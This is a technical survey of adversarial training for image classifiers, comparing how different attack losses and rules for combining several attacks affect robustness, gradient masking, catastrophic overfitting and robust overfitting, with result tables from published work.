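No table seems to cover every pairing of the common training losses and test losses, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest is a small one by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD on cross-entropy and another against PGD on the margin loss. They gave vulnerable images more weight in both runs, so neither is plain adversarial training.

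| Training attack | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| Margin | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |

Each network is about two points more accurate than the other against the loss it was trained on, and the two are equal under AutoAttack. Changing the training loss changed which attack the network resisted best but did not make it more robust overall. Unseen failures would produce this pattern, but slight masking in each network could too. Margin training did not lower accuracy under AutoAttack here, so the drop of two to three points that Gowal and colleagues measured may depend on the network or the training recipe.

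Gao and colleagues wanted to explain a much larger gap, found with geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT). On a ResNet-18, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 56.29% under PGD on cross-entropy, 45.77% under the margin loss and 32.57% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training had 51.16%, 49.74% and 48.57% under the same attacks. GAIRAT gives the most weight to images that PGD breaks in few steps, and about four fifths of the training images end up with a weight below 0.2, compared with an average of 1.

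According to Gao and colleagues, the images most vulnerable to an attack on cross-entropy are often not those most vulnerable to a margin attack, so GAIRAT gives too little weight to images on which a margin attack would succeed. But GAIRAT still did poorly under the margin attack when they trained it against that attack. The network had seen those failures in training, so a lack of exposure to them can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues blame the weighting rule, which they consider suitable only for PGD on cross-entropy.

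Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that GAIRAT causes gradient masking. They multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack, which lowered a GAIRAT network's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the same change weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely affected GAIRAT, so the usual test with more steps would have missed the problem.

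The rescaling test is not decisive evidence of masking, because larger logits also make a cross-entropy attack behave much like a margin attack, and the margin attack could be finding unseen failures. The AutoAttack result is better evidence. GAIRAT loses another 13 points between the margin attack and AutoAttack, while the ordinary network loses about one, which suggests that the margin attack was stalling on GAIRAT too.

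The results in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) are similarly ambiguous. As the training budget grew beyond 0.075 (about 19/255), accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy rose and accuracy under the margin loss fell. The paper attributes this to the networks having seen more and more adversarial examples made with cross-entropy and none made with the margin loss. Masking of the cross-entropy gradient would also produce both changes.

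### How single-step training collapses

The largest gaps arise even when the loss stays the same. Ten attack steps per image make training slow, so many researchers use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step the size of the whole budget. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 finished with 75.43% accuracy on clean images, 94.22% under FGSM, 1.49% under ten-step PGD and 0% under Auto-PGD. At its best checkpoint, the same network had 42.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

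A higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a plain warning that the attack no longer works. Tramèr and colleagues explain how training can lead there. FGSM training lowers the loss at the one point that the attack reaches, $x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}$. A network can achieve a low loss there by being robust throughout the budget. It can also do so by bending its loss surface until the gradient at $x$ no longer leads to a bad point:

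$$L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}),\, y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Both solutions make the training loss small, so the objective does not favor the robust one. This is possible because the same weights determine both the network's answers and the attack's gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of solution in the Inception v3 network from the table of tests. The network was trained against an attack that takes a single step towards the least likely class. That attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Its examples also became weaker against other networks. Those made on the adversarially trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those made on the ordinary network. Overfitting to one kind of example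 would not explain these results, because the attack itself had become weaker.

Adding a random step before the gradient step, so that the attack computed the gradient a little away from the original image, raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one produced an error rate of only 58.3%, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem, since an MNIST network trained this way had more than 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

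The loss in collapsed CIFAR-10 networks has a shape similar to that in the one-input example. *SORA* tested a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 by attacking it with single steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The errors lie between the image and the point that the training attack reaches.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch. Within a single epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. At the centre of the event, two checkpoints only 100 batches apart had these values:

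| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Because a running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, Pan could measure the training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value. Training therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust solution.

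It is less clear why the weights move away in the first place. Pan describes a drift caused by training noise, and found that the collapsed weights did not have a better training loss. Under Tramèr and colleagues' argument, training could push the weights more directly, since bending the loss surface is one way to lower the objective. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, which random noise alone would not produce.

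The ordinary training log is not a reliable warning that accuracy is about to collapse. The training attack's direction starts to diverge from the PGD direction 200 to 300 batches before accuracy falls, but this shows up only in measurements taken within the epoch. Short multi-step tests can also be misleading. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD succeeded on nearly every example.

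Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops. This works only with a modified training loss, because in plain FGSM training the average eventually drifts too. Using more attack steps is a simpler protection. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to masked gradients without special precautions, and they found no significant gain from using more than ten.

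### Masking after multi-step training

Training with ten attack steps does not rule out milder gradient masking. A network trained with MART, a method that handles misclassified images differently from the rest, had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under Gowal and colleagues' stronger suite of attacks. This drop was the worst they saw, and it occurred in a large network trained with extra data. On their standard network, MART was about one point better than ordinary adversarial training when neither used extra data, and about equal to it when both did.

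A weak test can also lead researchers to keep a less robust checkpoint during training. They usually keep the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. If the validation attack misses many adversarial examples, this rule favours the checkpoints where it misses the most.

Label smoothing is another source of masking, and Ma and colleagues had already linked it to imbalanced gradients. It lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to $1 - s$ and divides $s$ among the other classes. With ten classes and $s = 0.75$, the targets are 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the others. Training then rewards a lead of only log 3, or 1.10, in the correct logit and penalises anything larger. If the network learns to give this same small lead all around an image, the loss there is nearly flat and its gradient gives the attack little useful information.

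Naseer and colleagues demonstrated the effect by combining smoothing with single-step training from a large random start. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% without smoothing and about 75% with $s = 0.75$. The table compares a larger network trained in the same way with one trained using ten-step PGD and $s = 0.5$. All attacks took 20 steps.

| Data and training | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin | Steered attack |
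|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 74.5 | 68.4 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, single-step | 41.2 | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ten-step | 47.5 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ten-step | 25.9 | 23.7 | 24.9 |

On the single-step networks, switching the attack from cross-entropy to the margin loss reveals some of the false robustness, but most of it stays hidden. Gradient masking would probably have hindered a second loss in the training attack too. With ten-step training, the three attacks give nearly the same results, so smoothing alone did not cause the masking.

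The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiment because it treats smoothing as always shrinking the gradient that updates the network. But when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, smoothing that class's target from 1 to 0.25 increases the size of its logit's gradient from 0.1 to 0.65.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a well-known case in which more steps were enough to overturn a published result. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits for an image and its altered version. In simplified form, the weight update minimises

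$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x + \delta^*)\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance between logits and $\delta^*$ comes from the training attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and a random target class for each attack, the reported robust accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the original evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the image, so PGD needed more steps to escape that area. The method's inventors accepted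 the result for the models they had released, but said that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a different released model, for Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten PGD steps, 10.0% under 400 larger steps and 3.6% with 100 random restarts. They also trained an MNIST network with a variant that needs less compute and pairs clean images with one another. Its accuracy fell from 62.4% under the default attack to 29.1% with more and larger steps, and to 4.1% with 10,000 restarts. Restarts add little when a network's loss surface is not distorted, so such a large effect is a sign of distortion. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reduced the MNIST network's accuracy only to 44.8%, so it missed many of the failures found with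 restarts.

Pairing clean and altered images sometimes led to slightly higher accuracy under attack. After the strongest attack on MNIST, a network with adversarial logit pairing kept 88.9% accuracy, about the same as the 88.0% from ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with twice the usual budget, a network with pairing kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for one trained on equal shares of clean and altered images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these small gains came from real robustness or from masking that their attacks had failed to overcome.

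The training attack is a more likely cause of logit pairing's failure on ImageNet than the pairing term. The attack aimed at one chosen wrong class per image, which Engstrom and colleagues criticised because it then no longer searches for the worst change within the budget. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet gave better robustness when its attack had no fixed target. The pairing term alone probably does not explain the failure, because one of Gowal and colleagues' best networks used almost the same objective as logit pairing and kept 52.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger suite. That network was trained with cross-entropy in the attack and a KL term that pairs the outputs for clean and altered images.

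## How several attack losses are combined in training

Training against several attack losses changes how the altered images are made, but the weight update can stay the same. For each batch of images, the training loop has three steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each of the attack losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$. This gives the perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$.
2. Combine the altered images by some rule.
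3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the result.

Some rules combine the losses inside a single PGD run, so they produce only one perturbation $\delta$. In the table, $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on the image altered by attack $i$. The last column counts gradient passes (each a forward and then a backward run through the network) for three losses and ten steps.

| Rule | What the weight update lowers | Passes |
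|---|---|---|
| Average | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell_i$ | 33 |
| Worst case | $\max_i \ell_i$ | 31 |
| Random draw | $\ell_i$ for one $i$, drawn with probability $\pi_i$ for each batch | 11 |
| Switch | cross-entropy at $x+\delta$, where PGD climbs $L_1$ for some steps and then $L_2$ | 11 |
| Sum | cross-entropy at $x+\delta$, where PGD climbs $\sum_i \lambda_i L_i$ | 11 |
| Learned weights | $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where training also adjusts the weights $w_i$ | 33 |

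Training against one loss takes 11 passes, ten for the attack and one for the update. The worst-case rule takes 31 passes with three losses and 91 with nine, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10. It also needs a forward pass on each altered image to compare them. Averaging takes 33 passes with three losses and 99 with nine, because the update needs a pass for every altered image.

A random draw with equal probabilities has the same expected weight update as averaging, but individual updates vary more. Switching losses during an attack takes as little compute as a random draw, though it divides a short search between the losses. Antoniou and colleagues gave each loss 50 steps in their tests, while a ten-step training attack would have about five for each. Five steps of 2/255 add up to 10/255, just over a budget of 8/255.

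### One image under the average and worst-case rules

Suppose a network trains on the two-pixel cat image against two attacks, one using the dog margin and the other the horse margin, both with a budget of 8. The attacks end at different corners.

| Attack | Change | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog margin | (8, −8) | dog | 0.817 |
| Horse margin | (8, 8) | cat | 0.530 |

The average rule gives a training loss of 0.673, and the worst-case rule gives 0.817. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the cat logit is $p_{\text{cat}} - 1$, which is −0.558 at the dog corner and −0.411 at the horse corner. Averaging halves both values, so about 42% of the total gradient on the cat logit comes from the horse-corner image, which the network already classifies correctly. The worst-case rule trains only on the misclassified image at the dog corner.

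The horse image may still be useful, because weight updates move all the borders and the average rule keeps training on the horse side even while that side is safe. But averaging can count one failure twice. An attack on the truck margin also ends at (8, −8), so adding it raises the average to 0.721 without adding a new image, while the worst-case loss stays the same.

The worst-case rule needs a common score for all the altered images, because attack losses have different scales. Cross-entropy is higher than the margin loss on any given image, so judging each attack by its own loss would favour the cross-entropy attack. Scoring every image by cross-entropy avoids this problem but can still discard an adversarial example. In the ten-class example, the rule would keep output A, which is correct, over output B, which is wrong, whereas scoring by the margin loss would keep B.

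### BETA adversarial training

The most direct test of training on several attack losses is BETA adversarial training, by Robey and colleagues. It uses the per-class margins as its attack losses and keeps the worst result, as Proposition 1 recommends. For each training image, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start one perturbation for each wrong class $j$.
2. For a fixed number of steps, move each perturbation to raise its own margin, $z_j - z_y$. The steps can use a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop. After each step, move the perturbation back inside the budget and the valid range of pixel values.
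3. Keep the perturbation with the highest margin.
4. Update the network to lower the cross-entropy on that altered image.

The algorithm discards eight of its nine altered images on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues describe a smoother version that trains on all of them, with the weights

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{\mu M_k}}$$

where $M_j$ is the margin that the attack on class $j$ reached. The constant $\mu$ moves the rule between the average, at $\mu = 0$, and the worst case, as $\mu$ grows. For the cat image, the margins are 0.12 for dog, −1.78 for horse and −3.44 for truck. With $\mu = 1$, the weights are 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, so the update concentrates on the dog image without ignoring the horse image.

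### Robust overfitting

The main benefit of BETA training appears late in training. Robust overfitting is a decline in robust accuracy on test images as training continues, even though the network keeps improving on its altered training images. Robust accuracy typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then falls. This decline is slower and smaller than the collapse in single-step training, and clean accuracy hardly falls.

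Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. For each method, they tested both the checkpoint that did best on validation images and the last checkpoint. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean, best | Ten-step PGD, best | Ten-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
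| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 49.08 | 41.12 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 44.02 | 43.22 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Ten-step BETA and ordinary PGD training have nearly the same robust accuracy under Auto-PGD at their best checkpoints, 44.32% and 44.36%. At the last checkpoint, BETA has 44.12% and PGD has 42.62%. BETA's gain therefore comes from avoiding the late decline.

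Training with PGD and keeping the best checkpoint achieves the same robust accuracy as BETA, with 11 gradient passes per update instead of 91. At that robust accuracy, BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. With 20 steps, BETA's best robust accuracy is 0.9 points higher than PGD's, but it needs 181 passes per update and its clean accuracy is lower than PGD's.

In the table, the last PGD checkpoint has 42.62% accuracy under Auto-PGD but only 39.90% under ten-step PGD and 39.45% under 40-step PGD. This is odd because Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack. The Auto-PGD figure may reflect different attack settings or a different set of test images, or it may be a mistake.

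Robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the last PGD checkpoint is at most 39.45% robust if the tests used the same images. The lowest figure for the last ten-step BETA checkpoint is 44.12%, so the difference would be 4.7 points instead of 1.5. For the best checkpoints, the lowest figures are 43.64% for PGD, measured with the BETA attack, and 44.32% for BETA. The late decline is therefore probably larger than the Auto-PGD results suggest, while the difference at the peak remains small.

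Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. Their experiment cannot establish this, because their attack, BETA, both replaces cross-entropy with margins and runs nine searches instead of one. Training with a single margin search, or with nine restarts on cross-entropy, would help separate the two effects.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, 2026) describes work that offers a competing explanation for robust overfitting. That work links it to hard labels, which give the correct class a target probability of 1, and replaces them with softer labels from the network's own predictions. Hard labels can't be a sufficient cause, since BETA training also uses them and its robustness barely declines.

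### Guided adversarial training

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, combine two losses in one search. Their attack maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y} p_j(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda \, \lVert p(x+\delta) - p(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The first part is a margin between probabilities. The second, a guiding term, rewards any change in the network's output. Its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most, so it tends to reinforce the direction of earlier steps. In a long attack, $\lambda$ falls to zero, which makes the search a gradual switch from the combined loss to the margin alone.

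For single-step training, Sriramanan and colleagues replace the margin with cross-entropy and keep the guiding term. They first add random noise to the image to get past any gradient masking near it. They set $\lambda$ to zero in the attack on every other iteration, so training alternates between two attack losses. The update lowers cross-entropy on clean and altered images and penalises the distance between the model's outputs on the two.

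A second version applies the idea to ten-step TRADES training, replacing the usual KL attack with the guided attack in alternate iterations. The table compares both versions with existing methods on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-step method | ResNet-18 | 82.83 | 43.12 |
| Guided, single-step | ResNet-18 | 80.49 | 47.30 |
| Earlier single-step method | WideResNet-34-10 | 82.05 | 43.14 |
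| Guided, single-step | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.17 | 50.27 |
| TRADES, ten steps | ResNet-18 | 81.73 | 48.75 |
| TRADES with guided attack, ten steps | ResNet-18 | 81.32 | 49.62 |
| TRADES, ten steps | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.18 |
| TRADES with guided attack, ten steps | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.58 | 53.32 |

With a single attack step, guided training improves robust accuracy by four to seven points. On the ResNet-18, it also beats ordinary ten-step PGD training, which reaches 44.57%. Part of this gain may come from the penalty in the weight update, which smooths the network's output around each image and makes a single gradient more reliable.

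With ten steps, the gain is 0.87 points on the smaller network and 0.14 on the larger one, where clean accuracy falls by 1.34 points. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that the strength of the attack limits single-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training. If so, a better attack loss helps less once the search is long enough.

The ten-step experiment also gives weak evidence for training on two losses instead of the stronger one alone. Using the guided attack in every iteration improved TRADES slightly, and alternating it with the usual attack improved it further, but the combined gain was below one point.

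### Adding losses and learning attack settings

The simplest way to combine attack losses is to add them. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems devise better machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial trainer written by GPT-5.4. The trainer's attack maximises cross-entropy plus a margin term. When updating the network, the trainer gives more weight to images on which the network has low confidence or a small margin.

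When losses are summed, the one with the larger gradient has more influence. At the unchanged cat image, the gradient of cross-entropy is (0.027, −0.011) and that of the margin loss is (0.090, −0.050). If both losses have a weight of 1, the margin loss contributes about four fifths of the sum, so the attack behaves much like a margin attack. The margin loss's share grows as the network becomes more confident during training.

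Methods that learn an attack strategy can resemble training on several losses but vary something else. LAS-AT, for example, learns to produce a different attack strategy for each image, according to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025). Gonçalves describes it as adjusting the strength of the attack. Changing the strength of an attack on the same loss can change which failures training finds, but it does not combine several losses.

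### Sending attacks across different boundaries

BETA uses one attack per wrong class but trains only on the strongest result. *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) instead trains on several altered versions of each image, chosen to reach different classes. It uses distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Both networks are vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class descriptions and so can handle classes they have not trained on.

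To spread the altered images out, the attack numbers the classes from 1 to $C$ and uses two competing objectives:

$$F_1 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} c \, p_c(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad F_2 = C - F_1$$

Minimising $F_1$ favours low-numbered classes, and minimising $F_2$ favours high-numbered ones. Both objectives also reward high cross-entropy in the student and the teacher, so that the altered images cause errors. The attack runs ten times per image with different weights on the two objectives. The student then learns to match the teacher on all ten results, weighted equally.

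The objectives depend on an arbitrary numbering of the classes. An output split equally between classes 1 and 3 has the same $F_1$ as a confident prediction of class 2. Different values of $F_1$ guarantee different outputs, but the attack may spread its images unevenly over the actual boundaries.

Dong and colleagues trained students on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and compared three kinds of attack. Untargeted attacks raise the cross-entropy of the correct class, and targeted attacks lower the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet and the average over three datasets that the student did not train on.

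| Training attack | ImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 28.05 | 16.20 |
| Targeted | 25.34 | 19.63 |
| Multi-objective | 35.72 | 24.05 |

On ImageNet, training against untargeted attacks produced more robust models than training against targeted ones, but on the other datasets it produced less robust models. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the range of decision boundaries that targeted attacks reach. Training against the multi-objective attack produced the most robust models in both cases, by more than four points.

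The gain depends on having several altered images of each photograph. Over 15 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.89% with one multi-objective image per photograph, slightly below the 31.44% for untargeted attacks. It rose to 34.16% with ten images, but only to 34.49% with thirty. Training took 55 minutes per epoch with one image, 99 with ten and 182 with thirty. A variety of altered images can therefore help even when one strong attack would find most of the errors. However, this result comes from distillation on vision-language models and may not apply to ordinary adversarial training.

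### Rules for mixing perturbation types

Most direct comparisons of combination rules combine several perturbation types, such as changes with a small $\ell_\infty$ norm and changes with a small $\ell_2$ norm, rather than several attack losses. They use cross-entropy for every perturbation type. The same rules can be applied to attack losses, but the reported accuracies don't carry over, because robustness to one perturbation type can reduce robustness to another.

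Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared averaging and the worst case with a rule of their own, Multi Steepest Descent. Instead of finishing a separate attack for each norm, it chooses between the norms at every step:

$$\delta_p^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_p\big(\delta^{(k)} + v_p(\delta^{(k)})\big) \qquad\qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \underset{\delta_p^{(k+1)}}{\arg\max} \; L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_p^{(k+1)}),\, y\big)$$

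Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest under norm $p$, and $\mathrm{Proj}_p$ moves the result back inside that norm's budget. The attack tries one step for each norm, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. A run can therefore combine steps for different norms.

The same rule could choose between attack losses. From the unchanged cat image, a step of size 2 on the dog margin leads to (2, −2), where cross-entropy is 0.467. A step on the horse margin leads to (2, 2), where it is 0.416. The rule would keep the dog step, and the attack would reach (8, −8) after four steps. Attacks under different norms can use the same gradient at each step because they have the same loss, but each attack loss needs its own gradient. With three losses, the rule would therefore save little computation compared with three separate attacks.

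Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a paper from NeurIPS 2021, instead learn a weight for each perturbation type. For each image, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, \ell_i - \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{1}{m} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

over both the perturbations and the weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The second term penalises unequal weights. If $\gamma$ is zero, all the weight goes to the highest loss, as in the worst-case rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights approach the average.

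For the dog and horse images, with losses of 0.817 and 0.530, $\gamma = 1$ gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36. The training loss is then 0.71, between the average and the worst case. If $\gamma$ is 0.287 or less, the dog image gets all the weight.

The table shows how often each network withstood attacks under all three norms, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. The last column is for AutoAttack, and the others are for a broad set of older attacks.

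| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.9 | 40.6 | 40.4 |
| Worst case | 42.1 | 34.9 | 30.8 |
| Choice at every step | 58.4 | 47.0 | 44.1 |
| Learned weights | 64.1 | 48.7 | 46.2 |

The worst-case rule does better on MNIST, and averaging does better on CIFAR-10. Choosing at every step improves on both, and learned weights add another two to six points. Training with learned weights took 1.15 times as long as training with the average and worst-case rules, which already run every attack.

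The simple rules were also hard to tune. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that only 10% of the settings they tried for the worst-case rule gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for Multi Steepest Descent gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks had more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks alone. Most of the drop came from an attack that uses no gradients, so training on several attacks did not prevent gradient masking.

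### When one attack dominates

Under the worst-case rule, training can end up using only one attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this player domination in *Cooperation or Competition* (CVPR). In their linear model, if one attack always has the highest loss, training with the worst-case rule or Multi Steepest Descent does not converge. Averaging does converge in that model.

The result does not transfer directly to deep networks, where both worst-case methods can beat averaging, but it does reveal a risk. To address it, the paper gives attacks a larger perturbation budget when their loss has a large gradient and a smaller one when the gradient is small. This improved robust accuracy for all three rules on the datasets tested.

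When one attack loss dominates another, the main effect is wasted compute. If the per-class attack breaks every image that cross-entropy breaks, a rule that scores images by margin may almost never choose the cross-entropy image. Training would then be close to single-loss training but would still run both attacks. Recording how often the rule chooses each attack's image would reveal this.

### Drawing one attack at a time

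Drawing one attack at random saves more computation as the number of attacks grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, mixed 21 perturbation types, including fog, blur and perturbations under three norms. They took adversarially trained networks and trained them for ten more epochs.

Their own method treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The reward $R_v$ for attack $v$ is high if training on it has recently lowered its own loss and the losses of the other attacks. The method then computes a score and draws attacks with probabilities proportional to it, multiplied by any preset importance weight:

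$$\tilde{R}_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

$N_v$ is the number of times the method has drawn attack $v$, so the second term favours rarely drawn attacks. The constant $\alpha$ weights the reward. Rewards use the logarithms of the losses, so an attack does not gain importance just because its loss has a larger scale.

The table gives a weighted average of robust accuracy over the 21 types and the mean training time.

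| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.46 | 27.43 | 56.33 | 47,241 |
| Random draw | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| Fixed order | 51.23 | 27.12 | 53.03 | 2,375 |
| Bandit | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 2,408 |

Drawing one attack at random matched averaging and took about a twentieth of the time. The bandit beat a random draw by 1.85 points on SVHN, but its advantage on the two CIFAR datasets was within the variation between runs. Using the attacks in a fixed order did worst, especially on SVHN.

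These figures are averages over attacks, which favors training that averages the losses or draws an attack at random. A network can have a high average and still fail on many images under at least one attack. Even so, the comparison makes a random draw a sensible baseline for mixing attack losses, which differ from one another much less than fog differs from an $\ell_1$ change.

### Weights that depend on which goals remain

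*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that searches for one altered image that fools every network in an ensemble, a group of networks that average their predictions. Each network has its own loss, and the attack combines the gradients of these losses with weights $w_i$.

A standard method chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, because a small step along that gradient raises every loss. It can give too much weight to a loss with a small gradient. In an attack on four networks, the loss for one network had an average gradient length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the others, and received 53% of the weight. The attack fooled all four networks on 25.2% of CIFAR-10 images; with equal weights, it fooled all four on 28.2%.

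Bui and colleagues add a penalty that moves weight away from the networks the altered image already fools. If it fools the first $s$ of $m$ networks, the penalty is

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{m-s}\Big(1 - \sum_{i=s+1}^{m} w_i\Big)^2$$

This is lowest when all the weight is on the networks that the attack has not yet fooled. The attack then fooled all four networks on 38.0% of the images.

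They also used the attack to train two ensembles of three networks. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training attack | Three identical architectures | Three different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 32.78 (80.43) | 37.36 (86.52) |
| Learned worst-case weights | 37.28 (79.01) | 40.40 (83.16) |
| Standard multi-objective | 33.04 (79.38) | 37.48 (82.04) |
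| With the penalty | 38.22 (79.22) | 41.32 (82.59) |

The penalty adds four to five points to the standard multi-objective method, but only about one to learned worst-case weights. All three alternatives to ordinary PGD lower clean accuracy by more than three points on the ensemble with different architectures.

The method would need changes before it could mix attack losses on a single network. The shortest-gradient rule depends heavily on the size of each loss's gradient. At the unchanged cat image, it would give DLR all the weight and the margin loss none, because DLR's gradient is much smaller and points in nearly the same direction. The penalty would not correct this, because cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR share the goal of making the same network misclassify the same image, so an altered image achieves it for all of them or for none.

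## Whether robustness carries over to attacks left out of training

Mixture training takes extra compute, which is wasted if a network trained against one strong attack also resists the others. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal "first-order adversary", meaning that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks, and training against several of them would only search more thoroughly for the same maximum loss.

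A held-out attack may use a different loss, a different search algorithm or a different limit on how the image can change. The conjecture has held up well for new losses, and for new algorithms unless the network masks its gradients. It doesn't cover new kinds of perturbation, and a network may keep almost none of its robustness against them.

### The evidence behind the conjecture

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on cross-entropy from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss therefore has many separate maxima of almost the same height.

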